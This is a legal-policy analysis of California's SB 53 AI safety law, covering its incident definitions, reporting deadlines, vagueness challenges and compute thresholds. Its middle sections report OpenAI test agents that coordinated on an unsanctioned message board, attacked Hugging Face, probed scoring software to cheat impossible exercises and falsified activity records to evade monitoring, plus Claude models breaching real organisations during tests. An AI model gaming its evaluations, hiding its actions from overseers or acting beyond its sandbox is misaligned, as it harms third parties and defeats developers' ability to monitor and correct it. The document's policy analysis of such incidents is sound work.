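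Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency may be too slow in an emergency and that a federal law should give experts legal authority to respond. SB 53 grants no such authority, so if a company wrongly dismisses a risk as immaterial, the state cannot stop the release under the act.

The argument from expertise is convincing for estimates of probability, since a developer can test its model in ways that outsiders can't. It is much weaker for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Knowing a model well may help a company estimate that the chance of 60 deaths is 1 percent, but gives it no special insight into whether the people in the train station should have to bear that risk.

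### Honest mistakes

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk has an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The developer needs both parts. Suppose it announces that its new model poses no material catastrophic risk, and an attacker then uses the model to kill 80 people:

- If its staff ran thorough tests and honestly estimated the chance at 0.001 percent, the exception probably applies, even though the attack happened.
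- If its staff estimated 3 percent and executives published the statement without believing it, they did not act in good faith.
- If the executives sincerely believed the statement but had ordered no tests, they acted in good faith but probably not reasonably.

Securities law treats opinions in a similar way. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. If two of a developer's five expert reviewers disagreed with its statement that "we believe the risk is very low", the developer would therefore be safer if it also disclosed their disagreement.

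The exception should make companies less afraid to discuss uncertain risks. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that penalties for false statements do more good than harm if companies also have to discuss catastrophic risk in detail. SB 53 requires large developers to do this, but they can still choose cautious wording that is hard to prove false.

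But the exception covers only the rule on false and misleading statements, not the duties to publish a compliant framework, follow it and report incidents. If a large developer sincerely but wrongly decides that the pandemic is immaterial and leaves it out of its framework, the state could argue that the framework doesn't comply, and good faith would not be a complete defence. The developer would be safer including the pandemic, giving its estimate and explaining why it considers the risk too small to need further safeguards.

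## Classifying a real incident

Unlike most of SB 53's duties, the duty to report applies after something goes wrong, when a frontier developer has to decide whether the event was a critical safety incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The attack became the first prominent test of the definition, and California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

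### Four kinds of incident

Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, any of these is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and a death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control of a frontier model causes a death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

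A developer must report stolen weights or loss of control if even one person is injured, and the injury needn't be serious. For example, the developer must report a model that escapes its control and causes one broken arm. If the escaped model instead destroys $900 million of property and hurts nobody, the developer must report it only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the act describes.

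The item on catastrophic risk doesn't specify a minimum amount of harm, but the harm probably has to pass the casualty or damage threshold. If an unsupervised cyberattack does $5 million of damage but could easily have done $1 billion, the risk of a $1 billion loss hasn't materialised, so the attack would count only on a loose reading.

The whistleblower chapter has its own version of the list, under which a theft of weights also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property of any amount. Weights are themselves valuable property, so almost any theft of them might qualify. The chapter uses the list only to define which employees it protects, namely those whose job involves the risk of such incidents, so the broader wording doesn't widen the duty to report. But it could extend protection to an engineer who guards weights against industrial spies, even if nobody expects a theft to injure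 anyone.

### Deadlines

California gives developers 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to tell the Office of Emergency Services. A separate 24-hour deadline applies to imminent dangers. The report can be short, but it must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

According to DWT, New York's 72-hour period can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain. If a developer found signs of deception on a Monday but needed three weeks of log analysis to confirm them, its New York deadline might be that Thursday. In California, it could argue that it hadn't yet discovered an incident.

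### What the agents did

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, using several models, including one it had not released. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

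Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to complete as set, and they looked for a way to cheat. Early accounts assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring software worked.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their activity. They believed the scoring software would use those records to check whether they had solved the exercise properly. In about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of what it did, always on a small scale.

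Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand unredacted records, but there was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The report is therefore good evidence of how OpenAI's agents behaved, but not of what OpenAI knew or when. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening.

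### Why the harm tests don't apply

The break-in meets part of the definition of catastrophic risk. It was a cyberattack, and if OpenAI didn't know about it, nobody was providing meaningful oversight. The agents had also arguably evaded their developer's control.

There are no reports of a death or an injury, which rules out the items on stolen weights and loss of control. Reported losses are far below $1 billion. An OpenAI representative told legislators that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Even if the cost of investigating counted as property loss, it would probably be far below $1 billion too. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits, and the total would have to be more than 2,500 times that.

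Fairly small changes to the facts would have changed the result:

| Outcome of the attack | Would OpenAI have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody hurt and losses far below $1 billion, as reported | Only if the deception item applies |
| Systems fail at a hospital and one patient is injured | Yes, if the attack was a loss of control |
| Nobody hurt and $900 million of property destroyed | Only if the deception item applies |
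| Nobody hurt and $1.1 billion of property destroyed | Yes, if the risk was foreseeable and material |

SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". OpenAI's representative told the legislators that the phrase has both technical and legal meanings. He said the company considers whether a model was pursuing the objective it was given and whether people could contain it. He declined to give a "categorical legal or policy classification" of the attack until OpenAI had finished investigating.

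### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The remaining item is deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined it in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found every part of it uncertain. Nobody outside OpenAI could then tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation largely answered that question, which makes the case for reporting stronger than it was in July.

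OpenAI could make the weak argument that the agents were trying to fool scoring software, not the company. OpenAI ran the software, and an employee who falsifies a timesheet deceives the employer even if only a computer reads it. A better argument is that the act requires deception "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer, while the agents were trying to get a better score. Whether grading an exercise counts as monitoring is debatable, but a developer would also use the activity records to find out what its agents had done.

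As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat. That probably doesn't affect the classification, since the act refers to using deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring and doesn't require the attempt to succeed.

Commentators disagree about the scope of the exclusion for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats it as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading is better because the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. If any evaluation qualified, a developer would never have to report deception during a test, when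 it is most likely to be running its least understood models.

The hardest question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because the attack caused limited financial damage and was far less severe than one that kills more than 50 people. They also note that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities makes its possible misbehaviour more dangerous, so greater capability alone can't be enough to meet this standard.

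However, hundreds of agents kept up an attack on a real company without their developer noticing. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A developer that had thought such an attack very unlikely would have good reason to raise its estimate of the chance of a much larger one.

It is unclear how large an increase in risk counts as material. Suppose that before July a developer put the yearly chance of its agents causing $1 billion in damage at 0.1 percent, and afterwards at 0.3 percent. The estimate has tripled but risen by only 0.2 percentage points, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether the relative or absolute increase matters. The law also requires that the "manner" of the deception demonstrate the increase. OpenAI could argue that the hacking was the alarming part, and that a few altered records added little. The state could answer that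 agents that can disguise their activity are more dangerous because their developer may not stop them in time.

A court could rule either way on this last part, though the others are probably met. Reporting is the safer choice for a large developer in that position, because a report takes a few paragraphs and failing to file one can cost up to $1 million.

Arnold and Llerena see a deeper problem in the wording. A developer must report only once it has established deception and increased risk, but much of the reason for requiring reports is to find out about such things.

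### When the deadline would have fallen

If the deception item applied, OpenAI's deadline would depend on what it had to discover before the 15 days began. OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the attack on 21 July. Counting from that date, the deadline would be 5 August, the day OpenAI first described the message board in public, at a security conference. Wijk and colleagues had made only their first visit to OpenAI by then, and they published three weeks later.

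OpenAI would therefore have had to decide whether the incident involved deception mostly on its own analysis, although SB 53 lets a developer amend its report afterwards. The deadline would have been later if the reporting period began only when OpenAI learned of the altered records. If New York's rule had been in force, its 72-hour period, counted from 21 July, would have ended on 24 July, provided that OpenAI already had enough evidence for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

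### The state's answer

At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later told the site that the legislature never meant SB 53 to require a report of every security breach at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the deception item didn't apply. The hearing took place 16 days before the August investigation came out. The office's view doesn't bind a court, and the attorney general, not the office, would sue over a missing report.

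Legislators were working from incomplete descriptions of the law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits deception, the only item in serious dispute. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told the hearing that a loss of control counts only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, but the act requires only one death or bodily injury.

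Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because that bill's definition of a safety incident included both a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls. It required neither an injury nor deception. But the event still had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about risk.

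OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to serious incidents during training and testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack, under the unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. The opening pages of the complaint don't mention SB 53.

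SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because the unfair competition statute prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state base a claim on a breach of another law. SB 53 also leaves existing laws in force, so OpenAI can't defeat the suit just by showing that it had no duty to report. SB 53 provides only civil penalties for a developer's breach of its reporting and safety duties, while this complaint also asks for an injunction and abatement (an order to remove the danger).

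The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade.

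If a court accepts this argument, the state could use it to help show that future attacks by test models are foreseeable under SB 53. But the argument would not show that an attack large enough to meet the law's thresholds is foreseeable, because the break-in was much smaller.

The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's public statement cited "80 known incidents". SB 53 would require a report of a loss of control only if it injured or killed someone, so it may be that none of the 80 had to be reported under that item. According to the complaint, OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents and has answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages.

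The state has yet to prove these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman, quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He added that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found.

That reply may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But the more widely developers knew of the problem, the harder it is to call the attack unforeseeable. Much depends on when they knew, and Anthropic found its own cases only after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look.

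### One of Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 logs of its cybersecurity tests and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It had disclosed a fourth case by September. At the August hearing, Anthropic's Kyla Guru explained what had gone wrong in the first three. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but an outside company running the tests had left the connection open. The organisations Claude broke into had names very similar to those of the made-up targets.

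If one of those break-ins involved a frontier model, its classification would again depend on deception, because Anthropic reported no injuries and no large losses. The answer is much clearer than for OpenAI. Claude didn't escape from a closed environment, because the connection was already open, and Anthropic's September assessment found no attempt at concealment. The false information was in the instructions Claude received. SB 53 would therefore not have required Anthropic to report the break-in, even though a frontier model had entered a stranger's computer systems without permission.

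An injury might not have changed that. If the organisation had been a clinic and the intrusion had harmed a patient by delaying treatment, Anthropic would have had to report the incident if it was a loss of control. But Claude was carrying out its assigned task against the wrong target, which points away from a loss of control under the factors OpenAI's representative described. The state could respond that nobody at Anthropic could have stopped the model, since the company learned of the intrusion only by searching old logs.

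Guru also said that one of the three incidents involved a model that wasn't a frontier model. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models, so Anthropic would not have had to report this one even if the model had injured someone.

### Whether anyone has filed a report

No company appears to have publicly reported filing a critical safety incident report under SB 53. According to The Next Web, none of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 triggered the law. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. That is doubtful if she meant the compute threshold, since Epoch AI had estimated that Grok-3 was above it seven months earlier.

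The lack of announcements doesn't prove that no one filed a report. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so a developer could have filed one without anyone outside the government learning of it. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack itself. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

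From 1 January 2027, the office must publish yearly figures on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. If the first report contains no incidents, outsiders won't be able to tell whether developers had nothing to report or decided that an event fell below the threshold, as the office decided about Hugging Face.

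## Whether the definitions would survive a vagueness challenge

If California had sued OpenAI for not reporting the Hugging Face attack, the company could have argued that nobody can tell what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means. A court that agreed could refuse to enforce that part of SB 53 as unconstitutionally vague. No court has yet ruled on the definitions in SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law, so the best guide is how the U.S. Supreme Court has treated unclear wording in other laws. Those rulings suggest that most of the definitions would probably survive, and that the wording about the degree of risk is the most likely to be struck down.

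### Hard to prove or unclear

In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law against offering or requesting child pornography. A lower court had found the law vague because it could imagine borderline messages. The justices answered that anyone can imagine close cases under virtually any statute. A law is vague when it leaves unclear which fact must be proved ("the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is"), not when that fact is hard to prove.

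A law is vague when it is unclear what it prohibits, even if the evidence of what happened is perfect. Difficulty of proof doesn't make a law vague, so a 65 mph speed limit is clear even if nobody can prove how fast a car was going. The U.S. Supreme Court gave "annoying" and "indecent" as examples of words that had failed because they called for subjective judgments without "statutory definitions, narrowing context, or settled legal meanings". An undefined word can therefore survive a vagueness challenge if its context or past court rulings narrow its meaning enough.

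| Element | What may be hard to prove | What the law leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | The total, if records are poor | Whether recomputation and synthetic data count |
| More than $500 million in revenue | Very little | When an investor controls a developer |
| More than 50 killed or seriously injured | How many people an attack would hurt | Which injuries are serious |
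| More than $1 billion in property damage | What the property was worth | Whether lost sales count |
| Materially contribute | What the attacker learned from the model | How large the contribution must be |
| Foreseeable risk | What the developer knew | Fairly little, since negligence law has tests for this |
| Material risk | The probability of an attack | How high the probability must be |

The numerical parts of the definitions are unclear in borderline cases. If a model passes 10^26 operations only when recomputation is counted, even perfect records would not settle whether it is a frontier model. This problem affects only models near the threshold, but the uncertainty about "material" and "materially" can affect any case, because the law sets no amount of risk or contribution to measure against.

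"Materially contribute" is safer from a vagueness challenge than "material". A court could borrow a settled meaning for it from California's jury instruction on causation, which excludes remote and trivial factors, although six justices in *Burrage* worried about a similar test. The settled meaning of "material" comes from securities law, where courts weigh an event's probability against its size to decide whether it would matter to a reasonable investor. The state would have to persuade a court to keep that weighing without the reasonable investor, for whom courts designed it.

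The reporting rule on deceptive models is even more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because it uses the uncertain word "material" twice. A catastrophic risk must already be material, and the deception must then show that the risk has "materially increased".

In *Williams*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt to protect criminal defendants in close cases. Developers would also have less protection than those defendants, because civil cases have a lower standard of proof.

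### What a number can and cannot do

A numerical threshold settles cases that fall far below it. If a company's largest model took 10^24 operations to train, the attorney general can't bring the company under SB 53 by calling the model dangerous. The model would fall far short of the compute threshold even if recomputation counted. Emptying a $40 million bank account also can't meet the damage threshold, whatever "material" means.

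The casualty threshold does this less well, because the size of a future attack is a guess. A thief can't take more than an account holds, but deaths from an engineered virus have no comparable limit. If an attack might kill anywhere from 5 to 5,000 people, the state can point to the upper figure, and the two sides would then argue about how likely it is.

A numerical threshold does not make the vague word next to it precise. A developer that knew a nerve gas attack would kill exactly 60 people would still have to decide whether a 1 percent chance of the attack was material. Raising or lowering the number of deaths in the definition would not settle that question.

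### Imagined crimes and real models

The best precedent for a challenger is the case of Samuel Johnson, who pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a felon. The usual maximum sentence was 10 years in prison, but a defendant with three earlier convictions for violent felonies faced a minimum of 15. One of Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. The law counted a crime as violent if, among other things, it involved conduct that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

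In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the residual clause of the Armed Career Criminal Act. Judges applying the clause had to imagine the ordinary case of a crime and estimate how dangerous that was, so they could not consider what Johnson had done with his shotgun. The Court struck the clause down because it combined uncertainty about how to estimate a crime's risk with uncertainty about how much risk was enough for the clause to apply.

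In an earlier case about attempted burglary, the majority pictured a guard or homeowner confronting the burglar, perhaps violently, while Justice Antonin Scalia pictured an occupant yelling "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running away. The clause gave judges no reliable way to choose between the two.

In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Supreme Court used the reasoning from *Johnson* to strike down a clause about crimes that by their nature involve a "substantial risk" of force. The government had been trying to use the clause to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident with two burglary convictions. The Court struck down a third clause of this kind in *United States v. Davis* (2019), over a dissent arguing that this one concerned the defendant's present conduct and not old convictions.

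But dozens of criminal statutes use phrases such as "substantial risk", and in *Johnson* the U.S. Supreme Court did not generally doubt their constitutionality when judges and juries apply the phrase to what somebody actually did. A driver who races past a school can be guilty of reckless driving even if no child was nearby, because the jury can judge the risk from the driver's speed, the road and the time of day.

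SB 53's fate could depend on whether a forecast about a particular model is more like the imagined burglary or the real driver.

A challenger would stress how much a developer has to imagine. One expert might picture a trained group releasing nerve gas in a crowded station and killing 60 people, while another might picture an amateur whose device leaks and injures three. SB 53 has no rule for choosing between these scenarios and sets no minimum probability for the deadly one, so it has both of the uncertainties identified in *Johnson*. The enacted text also describes the risk in general terms, as coming from "a frontier developer's" work on "a frontier model", without referring to any particular one.

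The state could answer that the duties are specific. A framework must apply to the large developer's own models, and the ban on misleading statements covers risk from "its frontier models". A developer can test those models, attack its own safeguards and study how people use the product. The judges in Johnson's case had to ignore facts of that sort, but here they are the main evidence. A developer can also consider both the trained group and the amateur and give each a probability, rather than pick one ordinary attack.

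The state has the better argument, at least for a model that already exists. Before training, the developer can only guess what the model will be able to do, so the forecast looks more like the imagined burglary. By release, the developer has test results, and after an incident it also has logs. But deciding whether a model's deception increased the risk of a later, larger attack still requires a forecast.

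The uncertain words in SB 53 also matter less than those in the gun law did. The clause in *Johnson* determined whether a defendant faced the longer sentence. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it can do that without a court deciding which risks are material. A penalty depends on the meaning of "material" only in narrower disputes, such as whether the developer left out a risk, misled the public about one or failed to report an incident.

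Under *Johnson*, SB 1047 would probably have been easier to challenge for vagueness than SB 53. The gun law in that case listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise" posed a serious risk. The listed crimes were too varied to show how much risk was enough. SB 1047 also followed its list with a catch-all for other grave harms, whereas SB 53 has a closed list of conduct.

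California couldn't defend the word "material" in its newer law just by pointing out that a 20 percent chance of a pandemic clearly qualifies. The U.S. Supreme Court has noted that it once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices as too vague, even though anyone would call $1,000 for a pound of sugar unreasonable.

### More latitude for business rules

Courts usually tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses. *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) concerned an Illinois shop that sold smoking accessories. The village required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", with fines of up to $500 a day. The shop sued before the village had enforced the rule, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it. According to Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, the decision means that criminal laws and laws that threaten constitutional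 rights need more clarity, while civil laws, economic regulations and laws that require a guilty state of mind need less.

SB 53 regulates businesses and carries civil penalties, both of which favour the state. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small, at less than 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, but fifty violations could cost the smallest company in the category close to 10 percent. A finding that a company misled the public about mass deaths would also seriously damage its reputation. In *Hoffman Estates*, the justices thought that a law's stigmatising effect might justify a stricter test even when its penalties were nominally civil.

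The government lost *Dimaya* even though it was also a civil case. Four of the five justices in the majority applied the strict test because deportation is such a severe penalty, and that reason hardly applies to a fine on a technology company. The fifth, Neil Gorsuch, rejected the idea that civil laws in general deserve a weaker test. If more justices came to agree with him, SB 53 would lose much of the advantage it gets from being a civil law.

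*Hoffman Estates* would also make it harder to find a good plaintiff. A business that plainly falls under a rule generally can't complain that the rule is unclear to others, and the shop admitted selling "roach clips", which the village's guidelines listed by name. A laboratory that has announced a model capable of autonomous cyberattacks would have similar trouble claiming that it didn't know whether its framework should cover them. A start-up with a borderline model has a more sympathetic case but less reason to bring it, because it doesn't face the million-dollar penalties.

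*Hoffman Estates* also required anyone challenging an entire business rule before it is enforced to show that it is vague in every application. A developer could argue that this requirement no longer holds, because *Johnson* rejected much the same one for the gun law, although it did not overrule *Hoffman Estates*.

Agency rules can help unclear wording survive a vagueness challenge. The village had a procedure for requesting an interpretation, which the shop didn't use, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted that in economic regulation, agency rules will often clarify an uncertain standard. New York's new office could publish rules on when a risk is material, but California's emergency office can't, so the same words may be safer in New York. A California court could still save the wording by reading it more narrowly. A federal court has less freedom to do so, because state courts have final authority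 over what a state law means.

The main argument against this latitude is that SB 53 regulates speech as well as business conduct. It compels developers to publish frameworks and reports, and it penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Hoffman Estates* called for a stricter vagueness test where a law interferes with free speech, because people who are unsure what a law prohibits tend to avoid saying things it allows. A developer unsure what "material" means might replace a frank paragraph about a 0.5 percent risk with something bland. This is a serious objection to the ban on misleading statements, though the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith answers part of it. It is a weaker objection to the duty to report incidents to the state, since those reports are confidential and mostly factual. *Williams* repeated that the Constitution has never required "perfect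 clarity", even of laws that restrict expression.

### Lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law, not even the US Justice Department, which President Trump ordered in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order focused on laws that interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with federal rules, and a vagueness claim would fit only under its general category of other unlawful laws. Lawsuits may still come, since the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027.

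Elon Musk's company xAI has made a vagueness argument against a different kind of AI law. In April it sued over a Colorado act on AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, education and similar matters (Insurance Journal, 2026). According to the law firm Baker Botts, xAI argues that terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination" are vague because the act leaves the attorney general to define them through later rules. That argument would not apply well to SB 53, which defines its central term using numerical thresholds.

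xAI also argues that Colorado is regulating work done entirely outside the state, since the company has its headquarters in California and no Colorado office. This claim would be easier to reuse, because a California laboratory could make the same complaint about New York or Illinois.

xAI's compelled-speech case against another California law, AB 2013, may be a greater legal threat to SB 53 than a vagueness challenge. AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes xAI's claims that the law exposes trade secrets and compels speech. The trade secret claim would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

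On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, but warned that xAI might eventually win on its speech claim. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could also nullify other disclosure laws already in force.

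*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) advises legislators to require facts, not judgments. SB 53 requires some facts, such as a model's release date and supported languages, but it also requires large developers to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, and those summaries are mostly judgment. A speech claim and a vagueness claim would therefore both focus on the disclosures that require judgment, and a developer could bring them together.

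A developer could also raise vagueness as a defence if the state sued it first. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. A lawsuit over that allegation would have depended largely on the wording of OpenAI's commitments, and a company would struggle to persuade a judge that its own written promise was too vague to follow. The California Attorney General's suit over the Hugging Face attack cites older statutes in its caption, so it could end without a ruling on what SB 53's definitions mean.

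## Setting and revising the thresholds

A threshold can be clear enough to survive in court and still apply to the wrong companies. The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53's definitions is a chance to correct this. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, tests the definitions on whether developers can tell early if they are covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

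### Five measures compared

| Measure | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually, except near the threshold | Fairly | Only roughly, unless the developer publishes its figures |
| Compute cost | Usually | Less than compute, because it also needs a market price | Only roughly |
| Revenue | Yes, once the previous year's accounts are ready | Yes, apart from deciding who is an affiliate | Yes for listed companies, often not for private ones |
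| Research spending | Yes, if the law uses the previous year | Depends on what counts as AI research | Partly, since listed companies publish a total but rarely the AI share |
| Measured capability | No | No | Yes for released models, no for models used in-house |

Revenue does best on these tests, but a company such as a supermarket chain can have high revenue and no AI models. None of the three tests measures whether a threshold identifies dangerous models. SB 53 combines revenue with compute. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), this is meant to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies.

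Measured capability is closest to what legislators care about, but it does worst on the first two tests. Suppose a law applied to any model that correctly answered 90 percent of the questions on a virology exam. A developer would learn whether the law applied to it only after paying for the training. The score would also depend on the prompts and tools the testers used, and a developer could train its model to do slightly worse on that exam.

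*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047, described compute as the most attractive cost-based measure but advised combining it with other measures. It expressed caution about thresholds based only on a developer's size.

### Why a fixed compute threshold drifts

The 10^26-operation threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above that size. No known model had then reached that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 1047 had already used the number, and SB 53 and its successors kept it.

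Since then, more models have crossed the threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. Many of those models will be well behind the leading ones.

Meanwhile, developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate has continued since Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a developer can calculate how much compute now matches a 10^26 model of that date:

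compute needed = 10^26 ÷ 2^(months since signing ÷ 8)

By 1 January 2027, 15 months after the signing, training a model as capable as the ones SB 53 originally targeted would take about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. If the compute required halves every 5 to 14 months, the figure is between 1.3 × 10^25 and 4.8 × 10^25. The whole range is below the act's threshold of 10^26, so a developer could build such a model and have no duties under the act.

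Newer models can outperform older ones trained with more compute. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the short formula. In DeepSeek's own tests, it beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, which Meta had released five months earlier and trained with more than 11 times as much compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5, but expected later models to use more again.

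The average rate may exaggerate how fast small models are catching up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the historical gain came from techniques that help most at large scale. If so, models trained with 10^24 operations have improved more slowly than the eight-month figure implies, and the threshold becomes outdated more slowly too.

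Training-compute thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses after training, while it works on a task, which can improve its performance. In December 2024, the ARC Prize organisation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7 percent in the standard test and 87.5 percent when it used about 172 times as much compute. Training compute was the same in both tests, so SB 53 would have treated them the same. Counting this extra compute toward the threshold would be impractical, because customers decide how long to run a model and the developer can't know that before training.

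The growing number of models above 10^26 is a reason to raise the threshold, while the falling compute needed for a dangerous capability is a reason to lower it. SB 53 doesn't settle which reason matters more. It directs the department to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier", which favours raising the number. But the act's findings, in AGORA's copy, also say that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

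Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But such a threshold does badly on SB 53's practical tests. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, which sets the threshold at 5 × 10^25, and a company starts training a model with 10^26 operations. Two months later, a competitor finishes a run of 2 × 10^27, which raises the threshold to 2 × 10^26 and exempts the first company's model. If the competitor keeps its run secret, nobody else can work out the current threshold.

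### Newsom's objection to measuring size

Newsom complained that SB 1047 left out small, specialised models, and warned that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

Some later evidence supports that concern. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

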